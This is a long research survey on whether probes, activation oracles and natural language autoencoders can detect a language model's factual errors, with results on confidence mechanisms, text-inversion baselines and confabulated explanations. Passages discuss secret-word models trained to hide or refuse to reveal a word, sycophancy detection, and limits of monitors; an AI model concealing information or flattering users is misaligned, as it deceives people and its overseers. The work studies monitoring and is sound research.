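Here h is the activation, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In an invented example with two entries, h = (1, 0.5), w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5 give σ(1) = 0.73, so the probe estimates a 73% chance that the token belongs to a fabricated name, date or citation. The researchers then compute an AUROC on answers the probe has not seen.

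A high AUROC means the activation contains something correlated with correctness, which may not be correctness itself. If a model tends to get short answers right, a probe can succeed by detecting length. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to rule this out by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether the added word was accurate. Short answers are then equally common in both classes, so the probe can't succeed using length alone. However, a non-linear probe can still exploit length by learning to accept "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones.

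A probe can also predict errors by detecting how difficult a question is. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes this shortcut. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison in a model that runs the same layers repeatedly, using activations from before the answer appeared. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for a baseline using token probabilities and features of the question. Across different questions, adding the activations raised the baseline's AUROC by only about 0.05. The activations do seem to contain a sign of error beyond difficulty, but the sample is small, and the 95% interval for the 74% result is 64% to 83%.

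### How well probes detect errors

Obeso and colleagues studied long answers, in which true and false details are mixed. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label each name, date and citation as supported or not, then trained probes on the labels. The results for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, were:

| Test set | Best uncertainty measure, AUROC | Linear probe, AUROC | LoRA probe, AUROC | Linear probe's hit rate at 10% false alarms |
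|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 65% |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 65% |
| TriviaQA (short trivia answers) | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 86% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 69% |

The uncertainty measures use token probabilities or the variation among several sampled answers. A LoRA probe also trains an adapter on the model, so it can compute new information from the text as well as read what the activations already contained. The HealthBench and MATH results are the most encouraging because the researchers kept both datasets out of the training data. The labels are noisy, though. In a test with planted errors, the labeling system caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged details.

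The probes worked almost as well on text written by other models, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC, even though the probed model had received the false statements as input rather than generating them. Much of the signal therefore seems to reflect how plausible a passage is, given what the model has learned about the subject, rather than anything specific to fabricating it.

Probes do not always transfer this well to new subjects. Bhandari and colleagues trained probes for three small models on TriviaQA alone. On HaluEval, another question set, their "True"/"False" probes scored 0.68 to 0.74, and ordinary probes scored 0.61 to 0.69. On PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and things, the "True"/"False" probes scored 0.57 to 0.68 and ordinary probes 0.54 to 0.64. Some of the PopQA difficulty comes from the marking, because the models often asked for clarification and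 the researchers' automatic check counted that as a wrong answer. Obeso and colleagues also found that probes trained on short answers lost about 0.10 on long ones, while probes trained on long answers lost under 0.05 on short ones.

Researchers disagree about whether non-linear probes detect a model's errors better than linear ones. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports nearly identical results for both kinds of probe on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with accuracy of at least 80% on ordinary-language tests. Bhandari and colleagues found that non-linear probes did better by 0.05 to 0.10. Their task may explain some of the gap, because it requires combining the answer's correctness with the added word, which is hard for a linear probe.

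In another experiment, run on one model (Gemma-2-2b-it), they kept only the strongest directions in the activations and retrained the probe. With 64 of 2,304 directions, the probe kept 85% of its above-chance performance on TriviaQA but only 56% on PopQA. With 16, it kept 72% on TriviaQA but was no longer reliably above chance on PopQA. So some of the signal that carries over to obscure subjects is in weak directions. NLA training rewards overall reconstruction, so a verbalizer could leave out these directions without lowering its score much.

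### Detecting a mistake without predicting the outcome

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave five model setups multi-step arithmetic problems and changed an earlier step in the model's working, for example by multiplying a result by ten. Linear probes distinguished altered from unaltered working with an AUROC above 0.98, and above 0.91 for kinds of mistake left out of their training. But the probes could not predict which alterations would turn a correct final answer into a wrong one, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53.

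The second result is less surprising than it sounds because the researchers had trained the probes to detect altered working, not to predict failure. A probe trained to predict failure might have done better. The alterations also lowered accuracy by only 4 to 8 percentage points, so there were probably few failures to predict. Still, an explanation that correctly mentions a mistake in the working may not help predict whether the final answer is wrong.

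The models did not mention the problem either, and the four setups without extended reasoning produced no hedging in 258 runs each. When the researchers had a model redo the altered step, the probe's alarm rate fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but answers did not improve. Goel and colleagues conclude that the state the probe detects does not necessarily cause the wrong answer.

### Confidence stored after the answer

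A model asked for its confidence could work out a rating on the spot or retrieve an assessment it had already made. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested this on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a newline, instructions for rating confidence, and a colon after which the model wrote its rating. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the newline can depend on the answer but not on the request for a rating. The researchers intervened in four ways:

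- They added a vector for high or low confidence. At the newline, this shifted the rating most at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, it worked best at layers 30 to 35. At the token just after the newline, it did nothing.
- They replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which drove the rating to the lowest level, then restored the original activation at the newline alone. The rating partly recovered.
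- They moved the newline activation from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same.
- They stopped the colon from receiving information directly from the newline. In a short version of the prompt, this changed up to 21% of ratings. Cutting the colon off from the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did.

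Together these results are good evidence that the model stores an assessment just after the answer and retrieves it later. Interventions at the last token before the answer had no effect on stated confidence. The assessment also reflects more than the answer's token probabilities, which explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 38% for the newline activation. However, stated confidence is only a fair guide to correctness, with an AUROC of 0.71.

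In a follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same position helps the model catch mistakes. Gemma answered 75.5% of 7,227 trivia questions correctly. When the researchers showed it each answer and asked whether the answer was right, it rejected only 32% of the wrong answers, along with 2% of the right ones. More than four in five of its rejections were therefore justified. It was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied, even plausible ones.

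A probe on the newline activation at layer 30 predicted which wrong answers Gemma would reject, with an AUROC of 0.96. The best combination of outward signals, such as stated confidence and token probabilities, reached 0.72. The 0.96 measures how well the activation predicts Gemma's verdict, not how well it predicts whether an answer is wrong. When Gemma approved a wrong answer, the newline activation usually indicated approval, so an explainer that read it perfectly would report that Gemma accepted the answer.

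The activation also contained a weaker sign of which errors the model could fix. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.61 whether the new answer would be right, while the outward signals predicted this no better than chance. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.77.

To test cause and effect, the researchers again replaced the answer's tokens with averages. They measured error detection by d′, which is 0 when a model's verdicts don't separate right answers from wrong ones at all. The replacement lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the newline activation at layer 30 raised it to 0.89. Removing the newline activation alone did not lower d′, apparently because the answer's last token carries the same information. At layer 27, removing that token's activation left d′ at 0.82, and removing both activations left it at 0.31.

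Probes could also predict the model's verdict from some later tokens, but restoring the activations at those tokens had no effect on the verdict. An explanation of such a token could be right that doubt is present but wrong that the doubt there affects the verdict. The choice of token also matters for tracking errors, since an investigator who explains only tokens before the answer or early in it may miss an assessment that forms at its end.

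### Familiar names and suppressed refusals

Recognizing a name can wrongly switch off a model's default refusal. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) found directions in activations that indicate whether a model recognizes a person or thing it can recall facts about. Lindsey and colleagues then traced how recognition affects refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Researchers asked a model which sport Michael Batkin plays, and the model responded that it had no record of him. Features that respond to almost any user request had activated features associated with being unable to answer, and features for unfamiliar names added to this effect. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed this default, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the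 model gave a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

The same mechanism appears in an error the researchers did not induce. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several of the known-person and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the model refused to answer. Apparently, the model had answered because it recognized Karpathy's name, without having retrieved a paper he wrote.

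This account is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the effects needed interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity. If the account is right about Karpathy, a faithful explanation would describe a familiar researcher and a question the model can answer, so it would sound like an explanation of a correct answer. The weaker activity might still reveal the error, but only if the explainer conveys how strongly a feature is active.

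### Errors that leave little trace

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for the same problem across 12,293 factual prompts. They prevented the last token of each prompt from receiving information from the subject's name and measured how much the predicted answer changed. They classed a wrong answer as driven by association if it depended on the name more than the average right answer did, and as unassociated otherwise. An example of the first kind is completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", a city strongly linked to Obama.

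The best probe separated unassociated errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.93 on LLaMA-3-8B and 0.92 on Mistral-7B. For association-driven errors, the AUROCs were 0.69 and 0.63. On LLaMA, answer probability detected association-driven errors at about chance level, with an AUROC of 0.49.

The contrast arises partly because the researchers defined association-driven errors by one way in which they resemble right answers. But these errors also resembled right answers in other parts of the computation, including the size of the activations at the subject's name. The probe's high score on unassociated errors may come largely from detecting obscure subjects, since the researchers did not match right and wrong answers for obscurity. Using only page views for the subject's Wikipedia article gave a score of 0.87 on LLaMA.

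Association-driven errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors overall and about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects. People probably ask about popular subjects more often, so these errors, which are the hardest to detect, may be more common in ordinary use than in the test.

Some confident errors occur even though the model has the right answer. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, found questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then changed the wording around them until it made a mistake. Between 9% and 43% of these mistakes were made with high certainty. Steering corrected up to 22% of errors where the model had the knowledge and less than 8% where it did not, which supports separating the two kinds of error. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models repeat some confident errors across different settings, so these errors are not just random. In these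 cases the activations may contain the right answer even when nothing in them indicates doubt, and an explainer could in principle mention that answer.

None of these experiments separately tests false statements that a model learned from its training text in the same way it learned true ones. Association-driven errors are the closest case tested. If a false statement appeared as often and as consistently in training as a true one, there is no obvious reason for its activation to look different, unless the statement conflicts with something else the model has learned.

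### What silence in an explanation can mean

A model may give a wrong answer while the explanation of its activation mentions nothing unusual. The error may have left no sign in that activation, which is plausible for a well-learned falsehood, or the explainer may have missed the sign or left it out. Readers can't tell which happened from the explanation alone, so an explanation that mentions nothing unusual doesn't show that the answer is right.

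Running a probe on the same activations helps show why explanations miss a model's errors. If the probe separates right from wrong answers and the explanations do not, the explainer is missing usable information. If both fail, it is more likely that the activations contain no sign of the error, although a different probe might still find one. The comparison needs many answers, because a probe that catches 65% of fabricated details and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones is unreliable in any single case.

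A probe's score is a benchmark that an explainer could exceed. The explainer might combine information in ways the probe cannot. It might also infer from the activation what the target model wrote and check that against facts it learned in training, especially if it is built on a more knowledgeable model. Its warnings could then be accurate even when the target's activation contains no sign of the error.

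## Whether explanations read the activation or guess from the text

If an explainer detects a wrong answer only by recovering the text from the activation and checking it against its own knowledge, an ordinary language model given the text could do the same. Explanations are worth the extra trouble only if they convey something such a model couldn't infer from the text.

### Answering from recovered text

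Suppose a user asks a target model which sport Michael Jordan plays. An explainer receives an activation from the end of the question and writes "basketball". The target model may already have retrieved the sport, and the explainer may have read it from the activation. But perhaps the activation contains only Jordan's name, and the explainer supplied the sport from its own memory. Researchers call it text inversion when the explainer recovers some of the input text and answers from that.

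The difference matters when the target model is wrong. If it has learned that Jordan played hockey, an explainer that reads the retrieved sport from the activation will write "hockey", but one that relies on text inversion will still write "basketball", which is Jordan's actual sport but not the one the model retrieved. The conflict between this explanation and the model's answer might alert an investigator, but any other well-informed model's answer would conflict with it too.

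### Baselines without activations

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two explainers: Patchscopes, which needs no training, and a decoder trained on the LatentQA questions. They call information privileged if someone can get it from a model's internal state but not by prompting the model. They used a dataset of simple facts that earlier studies had used to evaluate explainers. For example, to test the fact that the currency of the United States is the dollar, the target model reads a text that mentions the United States, and the explainer has to name the currency.

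For comparison, the researchers gave the same language model the input text and the question, with no activations. These are the average accuracies over six kinds of fact:

| Target model | Trained decoder | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The results varied by kind of fact. On Llama, the decoder scored higher than the text-only baseline at naming athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) but lower at naming the countries that foods come from (0.45 against 0.58).

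Because the scores are equal, we can't tell from this dataset whether the decoder was using text inversion. To test whether inversion was feasible, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input text from layer-15 activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. This also averaged 0.64 with activations from every token, but the best version with a single activation averaged about 0.3. Patchscopes averaged only about 0.1 when it had one attempt at the same layer. Its score in the table is higher because it gets one attempt per layer there and is marked correct if any attempt is correct.

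*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses text inversion deliberately. One model reconstructs the source text from its last activation, and a separate model answers questions using only that reconstruction. On texts of up to 64 tokens processed by Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 0.61, compared with 0.42 for an activation oracle and 0.48 for a LatentQA decoder. A training stage that rewarded reconstructions for leading to correct answers had raised its score from 0.46. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because the same model awarded the training rewards and the final scores. Still, an explainer can do well on questions about the source text without conveying anything the target model added to it.

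### Whose knowledge an explanation contains

Li and colleagues also built a test in which the target model had learned facts that the explainer had not. They trained target models on biographies and interviews of fictional people, then asked the explainers for six attributes of each person, such as country and favorite food. In one version of the data, the attributes fit the names, so that a person with an Italian-sounding name might come from Italy. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. In a third, they invented both the names and the attributes. The averages over the six attributes for Llama were:

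| What the target model learned | Trained decoder | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the names | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Shuffled attributes | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Invented names and attributes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder did well only when it could guess from the name. When the target had learned shuffled attributes, the decoder's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones. Most of Patchscopes' remaining success was on favorite sports and board games, which have few plausible answers, so its many attempts probably included some lucky guesses.

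The researchers then reversed the situation by training the explainer on the invented facts. The explainer averaged 0.24 when the target model had also learned the facts and 0.27 when the target had never encountered them. In the second case, the facts could only have come from the explainer, but nothing in its output showed this.

The zeros are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues used activations from the first 15 layers, and the target may retrieve a person's attributes in later layers. In the follow-up experiment, a probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, so the attributes may have been hard for any method to read there. The study also covers only two kinds of explainer and fairly small models. Activation oracles have broader training, and Karvonen and colleagues report that these oracles match or exceed other interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks.

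### Harder tests for activation oracles

In early 2026, a group of researchers tried the released oracles on tasks closer to what a safety investigator might need, and the results were much weaker. In one test, they gave Qwen3-32B math problems that were either complete or missing a necessary quantity. They picked out phrases that occurred in its responses to both kinds of problem, such as "No, because it's a", and asked the oracle whether information was missing. The model's state should have differed between the two even though the words were the same, but the oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases.

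They also asked the oracle why the model was about to change course in its reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, falling to about 5% after the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone. In another set of questions about the model's reasoning, roughly half the oracle's answers were too vague or generic to be useful. Vague answers are hard to score because almost nothing would show them to be wrong.

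In a more encouraging result, the researchers steered the model slightly toward talking like a pirate, and the oracle detected the change while the text still looked nearly normal. A language model that read only the text did not detect it.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* attributes some of the poor results to how the tests measured success. When asked to detect sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to please the user, the oracle answered "No" to almost everything, so its accuracy was 0.50. But it tended to give "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic cases, and ranking cases by that probability gave an AUROC of 0.83. This is not evidence against text inversion, because the model's reasoning may itself contain clues that it is being sycophantic. The oracle also did better with more activations. When asked to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to change course, it scored 1.26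 out of 5 from the last token's activation and 2.10 from those of the last 50 tokens. Qwen3-8B scored lower than 2.10 when given the full text and asked the same question.

The study's main contribution is a new set of training questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a piece of the target model's reasoning, splits it in two, and writes a question about the second part, which the oracle must answer from activations in the first part. Sonnet is told to choose questions that are hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. For example, if the first part sets up an equation, the question might be which method the model is about to use to solve it. The conference abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls these two requirements targetedness and solvability. Sonnet has to judge both without seeing the activations.

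The researchers also released AObench, a set of tests for oracles that includes detecting missing information, predicting the result of a calculation and finding a secret word. One test gives the oracle activations from the same words in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ in a meaningful way. On a scale where 0 is chance, the full set of changes raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.435, and the new questions alone raised it to 0.310. The score for giving specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, so the improved oracle is still often vague. The researchers describe the capability gains as marginal and the usability gains as substantial.

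Two other results suggest that these oracles do little more than simpler methods can. An oracle trained on a single narrow task could match a linear probe but never clearly beat it. In an early experiment, a model trained on the same task with the preceding text instead of activations did about as well as the oracle. The researchers are too unsure of this second result to treat it as strong evidence. If it is correct, oracles would add little to monitoring a model whose text is available, but they could still help researchers learn what a particular activation contains or examine a model that someone has modified.

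### Same text, different secret word

A cleaner way to rule out text inversion is to keep the text the same and change the model. Researchers can do this with secret-word models, by training copies of one model to hide different words. If an explainer names different words when the copies process the same prompt, the text can't explain the difference.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* tests this with three copies of each of four base models, where each copy hides a different secret word: "moon", "ship" or "snow". The prompts asked for the secret but contained none of the three words. At positions where the text was the same for all three copies, natural language autoencoder (NLA) explanations named the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. This is strong evidence that NLA explanations can convey something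 the text does not contain.

An explainer that often writes "book" will appear to have discovered a model's secret word whenever that word is "book", so it is important to check how often the explainer names each word for models hiding a different one. In a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* found "book" in 40% of explanations for copies that were hiding some other word.

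Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, also controlled the model's replies. They asked copies of Qwen3-8B for a hint about the secret word, then inserted a fixed reply such as "I understand." An oracle trained on the unmodified Qwen3-8B still recovered the word well from copies that had learned to give clues, but less well from those that had learned to refuse.

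A probe could distinguish the copies by any side effect of their training, even one unrelated to the secret word. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that this may be why their probes were almost perfect. The objection is weaker for the oracle, because nobody had shown it which side effects went with which word. To name the word, it probably needed something in the activation related to the word's meaning. That could still be a permanent trace of training rather than something the model was using when it replied.

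Bersia and Gaintseva then trained oracles on activations from the secret-keeping copies. One might expect this to make them better at reading those copies, but it made them worse. For copies trained entirely on clue-giving data, the average rates of exact recovery were:

- 94% for the oracle trained on the unmodified model
- 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word
- 35% for oracles trained on a copy with the same secret word

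The failing oracles still represented the word internally. Probes could identify it from the oracles' own activations far more often than chance, even though the oracles often confidently gave a different word. Removing the effect of oracle training from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the right word by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

The cause of this blind spot is unclear. The oracle may learn to ignore a concept present in every training example because that concept never helps it choose between answers. If so, an explainer trained on a model's own activations might also learn to ignore a mistake the model makes all the time.

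Repeated sampling can help separate reading from guessing. In a secret-word test in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. In the 19.4% of cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, accuracy was 94.3%. But checking for agreement would not filter out a habitual guess such as "book", because the explainer would repeat it each time.

### Knowledge a model cannot state

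Secret words are artificial, since researchers put them into the model. Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that Qwen3-8B had picked up in ordinary training but could not report when asked. They chose three attributes of a text's author:

- the age group of a blogger, from three options
- the period in which a book's author wrote, from three options between 1700 and 1920
- the native language of someone writing an essay in English, from nine options

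The researchers removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer. Then they asked Qwen3-8B for each attribute in 32 wordings, giving it either the document or NLA descriptions of activations from four to eight random positions in the document. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read the descriptions than when it read the document.

Bazzani and Mossing call this latent knowledge. An author's period affects which words are likely to come next, so representing the period can help a model predict text. But Qwen's chatbot training probably included little practice at stating the period.

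Given only the documents, Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better than Qwen, so the clues were in the text. The NLA descriptions made up for Qwen's difficulty in using those clues when asked. In the secret-word tests, by contrast, no reader could have worked out the answer from the shared text.

Qwen's improvement also may not have come entirely from its activations. It received eight descriptions for each position, or 32 to 64 per document, and combining that many guesses can improve accuracy. The NLA's warm start also used descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the NLA may have learned from a stronger model how to infer such attributes from a text's wording. A useful control would be to train another copy of Qwen on Sonnet's descriptions, give it the documents instead of activations, and see whether its descriptions helped as much.

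An investigator's practical alternative to an explainer is often to have a stronger model read the transcript. This works less well when the target is itself among the most capable models, and it fails when the relevant information has no effect on the text.

### Random and mismatched activations

Researchers can also test an explainer by replacing its input with one that should make it fail. Each control below tests for a different way the explainer could get the right answer without reading what the target model computed.

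| Control | What follows if the explainer does equally well |
|---|---|
| A random vector of normal length | The question and the explainer's habits are enough |
| An activation from a different prompt | Nothing specific to this prompt is needed |
| The source text instead of an activation | The task doesn't require anything the target added |
| The same text in a differently trained target | The explainer isn't responding to what training changed |
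| A target with random weights and an explainer trained on it | The input words and the network's structure are enough |

*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) used the first two controls in a different kind of experiment, which inserted activations from one model into another. Random vectors of the right length reduced accuracy to zero, so length alone was not enough to produce correct answers. Activations from the wrong example also reduced accuracy sharply, so the results depended on which example the activations came from.

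A random vector can be too easy a test, because it may look nothing like a real activation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) therefore draws random directions with the same pattern of variation as real activations. This tests whether any typical direction would affect the model's output as much as the one under study. A separate control refits the direction on shuffled training labels to test whether the fitting procedure alone could have produced the effect.

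Random networks address a problem that these controls miss. A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the input words, and those words may be enough to answer the question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in the brain of a dead fish. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on a trained network with probes on many randomized versions of it. The test computes

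p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of randomized networks and b is the number that score at least as high as the trained one. If 3 of 100 randomized networks did so, p would be 4/101, or about 0.04.

The researchers applied this to BERT, an older language model, using probes that predicted whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer easily beat guessing, but none did statistically significantly better than probes on the randomized networks, because words like "wonderful" are informative even after random processing. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. Comparing a probe only with guessing can therefore greatly overstate how much the trained model has computed.

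The same concern applies to probes for factual errors, which may partly detect rare names or unusual wording. The randomized-network control is harder to apply to explainers. An oracle or NLA trained on a normal model would probably produce nonsense when given activations from a randomized one, and that failure would be uninformative. A fair comparison would require training a new explainer on the randomized network, which takes a lot of compute.

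A design based on the secret-word tests may be more practical for error tracking. Researchers could insert the same wrong answer into two copies of a model, only one of which had learned the right answer. If the explanations flagged the error only in that copy, the warning could not have come from the text or from the explainer's knowledge of the subject.

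## How often explanations make false claims about the text

An explanation can combine accurate information from an activation with invented details. For example, an NLA might correctly identify a passage as being about Korean history but name a king the passage never mentions. Researchers have the text the target model was processing, so they can measure how often this happens by comparing the explanation with it.

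### Checking one claim at a time

An NLA explanation is usually several short paragraphs long and usually contains both true and false claims, so researchers score each claim separately. A language model acting as judge splits the explanation into single claims, then compares each with the text up to the token whose activation the explainer described.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA, with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. They sorted claims by how specific they were. For a text about Korean historical records, one claim about the theme was that the text concerned records of the Joseon dynasty, and a more specific claim, about an entity, was that it mentioned a historical figure named Jungjong. The most specific claims gave details, such as supposed quotations.

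Claims like these are the easiest to verify, because anyone can check whether Jungjong appears in the text. Lek and colleagues exclude two other kinds of claim from their rates: claims about hidden computation, which can't be checked that way, and predictions about upcoming text. Bazzani and Mossing also restrict their accuracy score to claims about the text. Published rates of false claims therefore provide little direct evidence about the claims that matter most for detecting a model's errors.

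The rates also depend on the rules for counting. Suppose an explanation makes ten claims, of which the text supports three, contradicts two and says nothing about five. Lek and colleagues would count seven of the ten as failures. A judge that graded only the claims the text supports or contradicts would count two of five. Judges also make mistakes. Haiku, for example, sometimes put claims in the wrong category. Lek and colleagues try to limit such mistakes by requiring their judge to quote the passage that supports or contradicts a claim.

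### Reading for themes and repetition

Claims about themes are right much more often than claims about details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that the Opus 4.6 NLA was right in 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about entities and 24% of those about details. Even the false claims are usually related to the text. In the Korean example, the NLA wrote that the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real collection of royal annals. The text was about Korean historical records but did not mention it.

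*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* found a similar pattern by testing what readers can learn from explanations. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account, then edited it into false rivals by changing one or two claims, such as "trademark" to "copyright". Another language model ranked the accounts using only an NLA explanation. The study scored it by how far it got from a baseline with mismatched explanations to a perfect ranking:

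gain = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

With a baseline of 0.50, for example, a score of 0.56 is a gain of 12%. That was the gain for explanations of Qwen2.5-7B, and it was about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. The same judge gained 92% to 100% when it read the conversation instead. Readers of the Qwen explanations gained 58% to 74% when they only had to pick out which conversation an account described. So the explanations usually conveyed what a conversation was about but were little help in choosing between two similar accounts of it. An activation oracle's answers gave a gain of only 19%.

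Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that claims an NLA repeated across tokens were more likely to be true. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations also made each claim in the final one. Because of this result, they read explanations for themes and give a specific claim more weight when it appears at several tokens. By this rule, an investigator would ignore "Wearing my white jacket", Anthropic's example of a phrase that an NLA attributed to a text that did not contain it.

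Under the rule, an investigator looking for fabrications would take a recurring theme of made-up records more seriously than a single mention of a particular forged document. But repeated claims are not independent evidence, because neighboring activations reflect nearly the same text. The rule could also lead the investigator to dismiss a real sign of an error that appears at only one token.

### Useful explanations that are mostly unsupported

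Lek and colleagues published the most detailed study of false claims in September 2026. They scored three qualities separately, using the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge each time but giving it different information:

- For usefulness, the judge saw only the explanation and answered questions about the source text or what came next.
- For support, the judge saw the explanation and the source text, and labeled each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
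- For writing quality, the judge saw only the explanation and counted defects such as unfinished sentences, repetition and statements that conflicted with one another.

The usefulness questions included 12 classification tasks, on matters such as topic, sentiment, verb tense and whether the text named a particular person. In another task, the judge had to choose the true continuation of the text from ten options. These are the results for the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released:

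| Target model | Classification accuracy | Right continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation those claims take up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

Explanations can be useful even when at least three-quarters of their claims fail the check, because a false claim can still contain correct information. The explanation that gave Jonn Hart's name as "Kristopher Ellis" was wrong, but a reader could tell from it that the text gave a man's real name. This is enough to answer questions about topic, pronouns or whether a person appears in the text. It is also often enough to choose among ten continuations, since most of the wrong ones are probably about something else.

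Lek and colleagues therefore added a harder test, using pairs of similar texts that gave different answers to the same question. For example, the judge might have to say who lent the book when the two texts were "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". An explanation that mentions only the lending of a book doesn't help with this question. Without an explanation, the judge performed at chance. With the right explanation from an NLA after its warm start, it typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 60% to 67% (converted from the study's logarithmic scores). After reinforcement learning, this rose to about 68% to 82%. So explanations carry some information beyond the general topic, and reinforcement learning increases it.

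### Whether training makes the problem worse

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, though there is some reason to expect it to fall. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations and found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. If true claims earn more reward, the verbalizer should learn to make more of them.

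The deletion results suggest why, since removing false claims related to the text hurt reconstruction more than removing unrelated false ones. Naming the wrong king from the right dynasty may therefore help the reconstructor rebuild the activation, and the verbalizer may do better by guessing a name than by leaving it out. The effects were also noisy for individual texts, so deleting a claim and measuring the loss is only a weak test of whether the claim is true.

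Lek and colleagues found that the problem did get worse. They trained new NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B using Anthropic's recipe. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose during training, as did the share of the text those claims took up, by up to 11 percentage points. Their headline result is a correlation between the fraction of variance explained (FVE) and a "confabulation index". It was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. The index is:

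I(t) = ½ [R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0)]

R is the share of bad claims, D is the number of writing defects per explanation, and time 0 is the end of the warm start. The name is a little misleading, because half the index measures bad writing. If R rises from 70% to 77% and D from 0.7 to 1.4, the index is ½(1.1 + 2.0) = 1.55, and writing defects account for 0.50 of the 0.55 increase. The real numbers seem to follow this pattern, since defects rose by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation and ended at about 1.4 to 1.6. High correlations are also unsurprising when two quantities both rise over the same training run, and they do not show that better reconstruction causes more false claims.

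Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B with a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had used. They had Claude Opus 4.8 score the NLA's claims, with partial credit for claims that were partly right. The score fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

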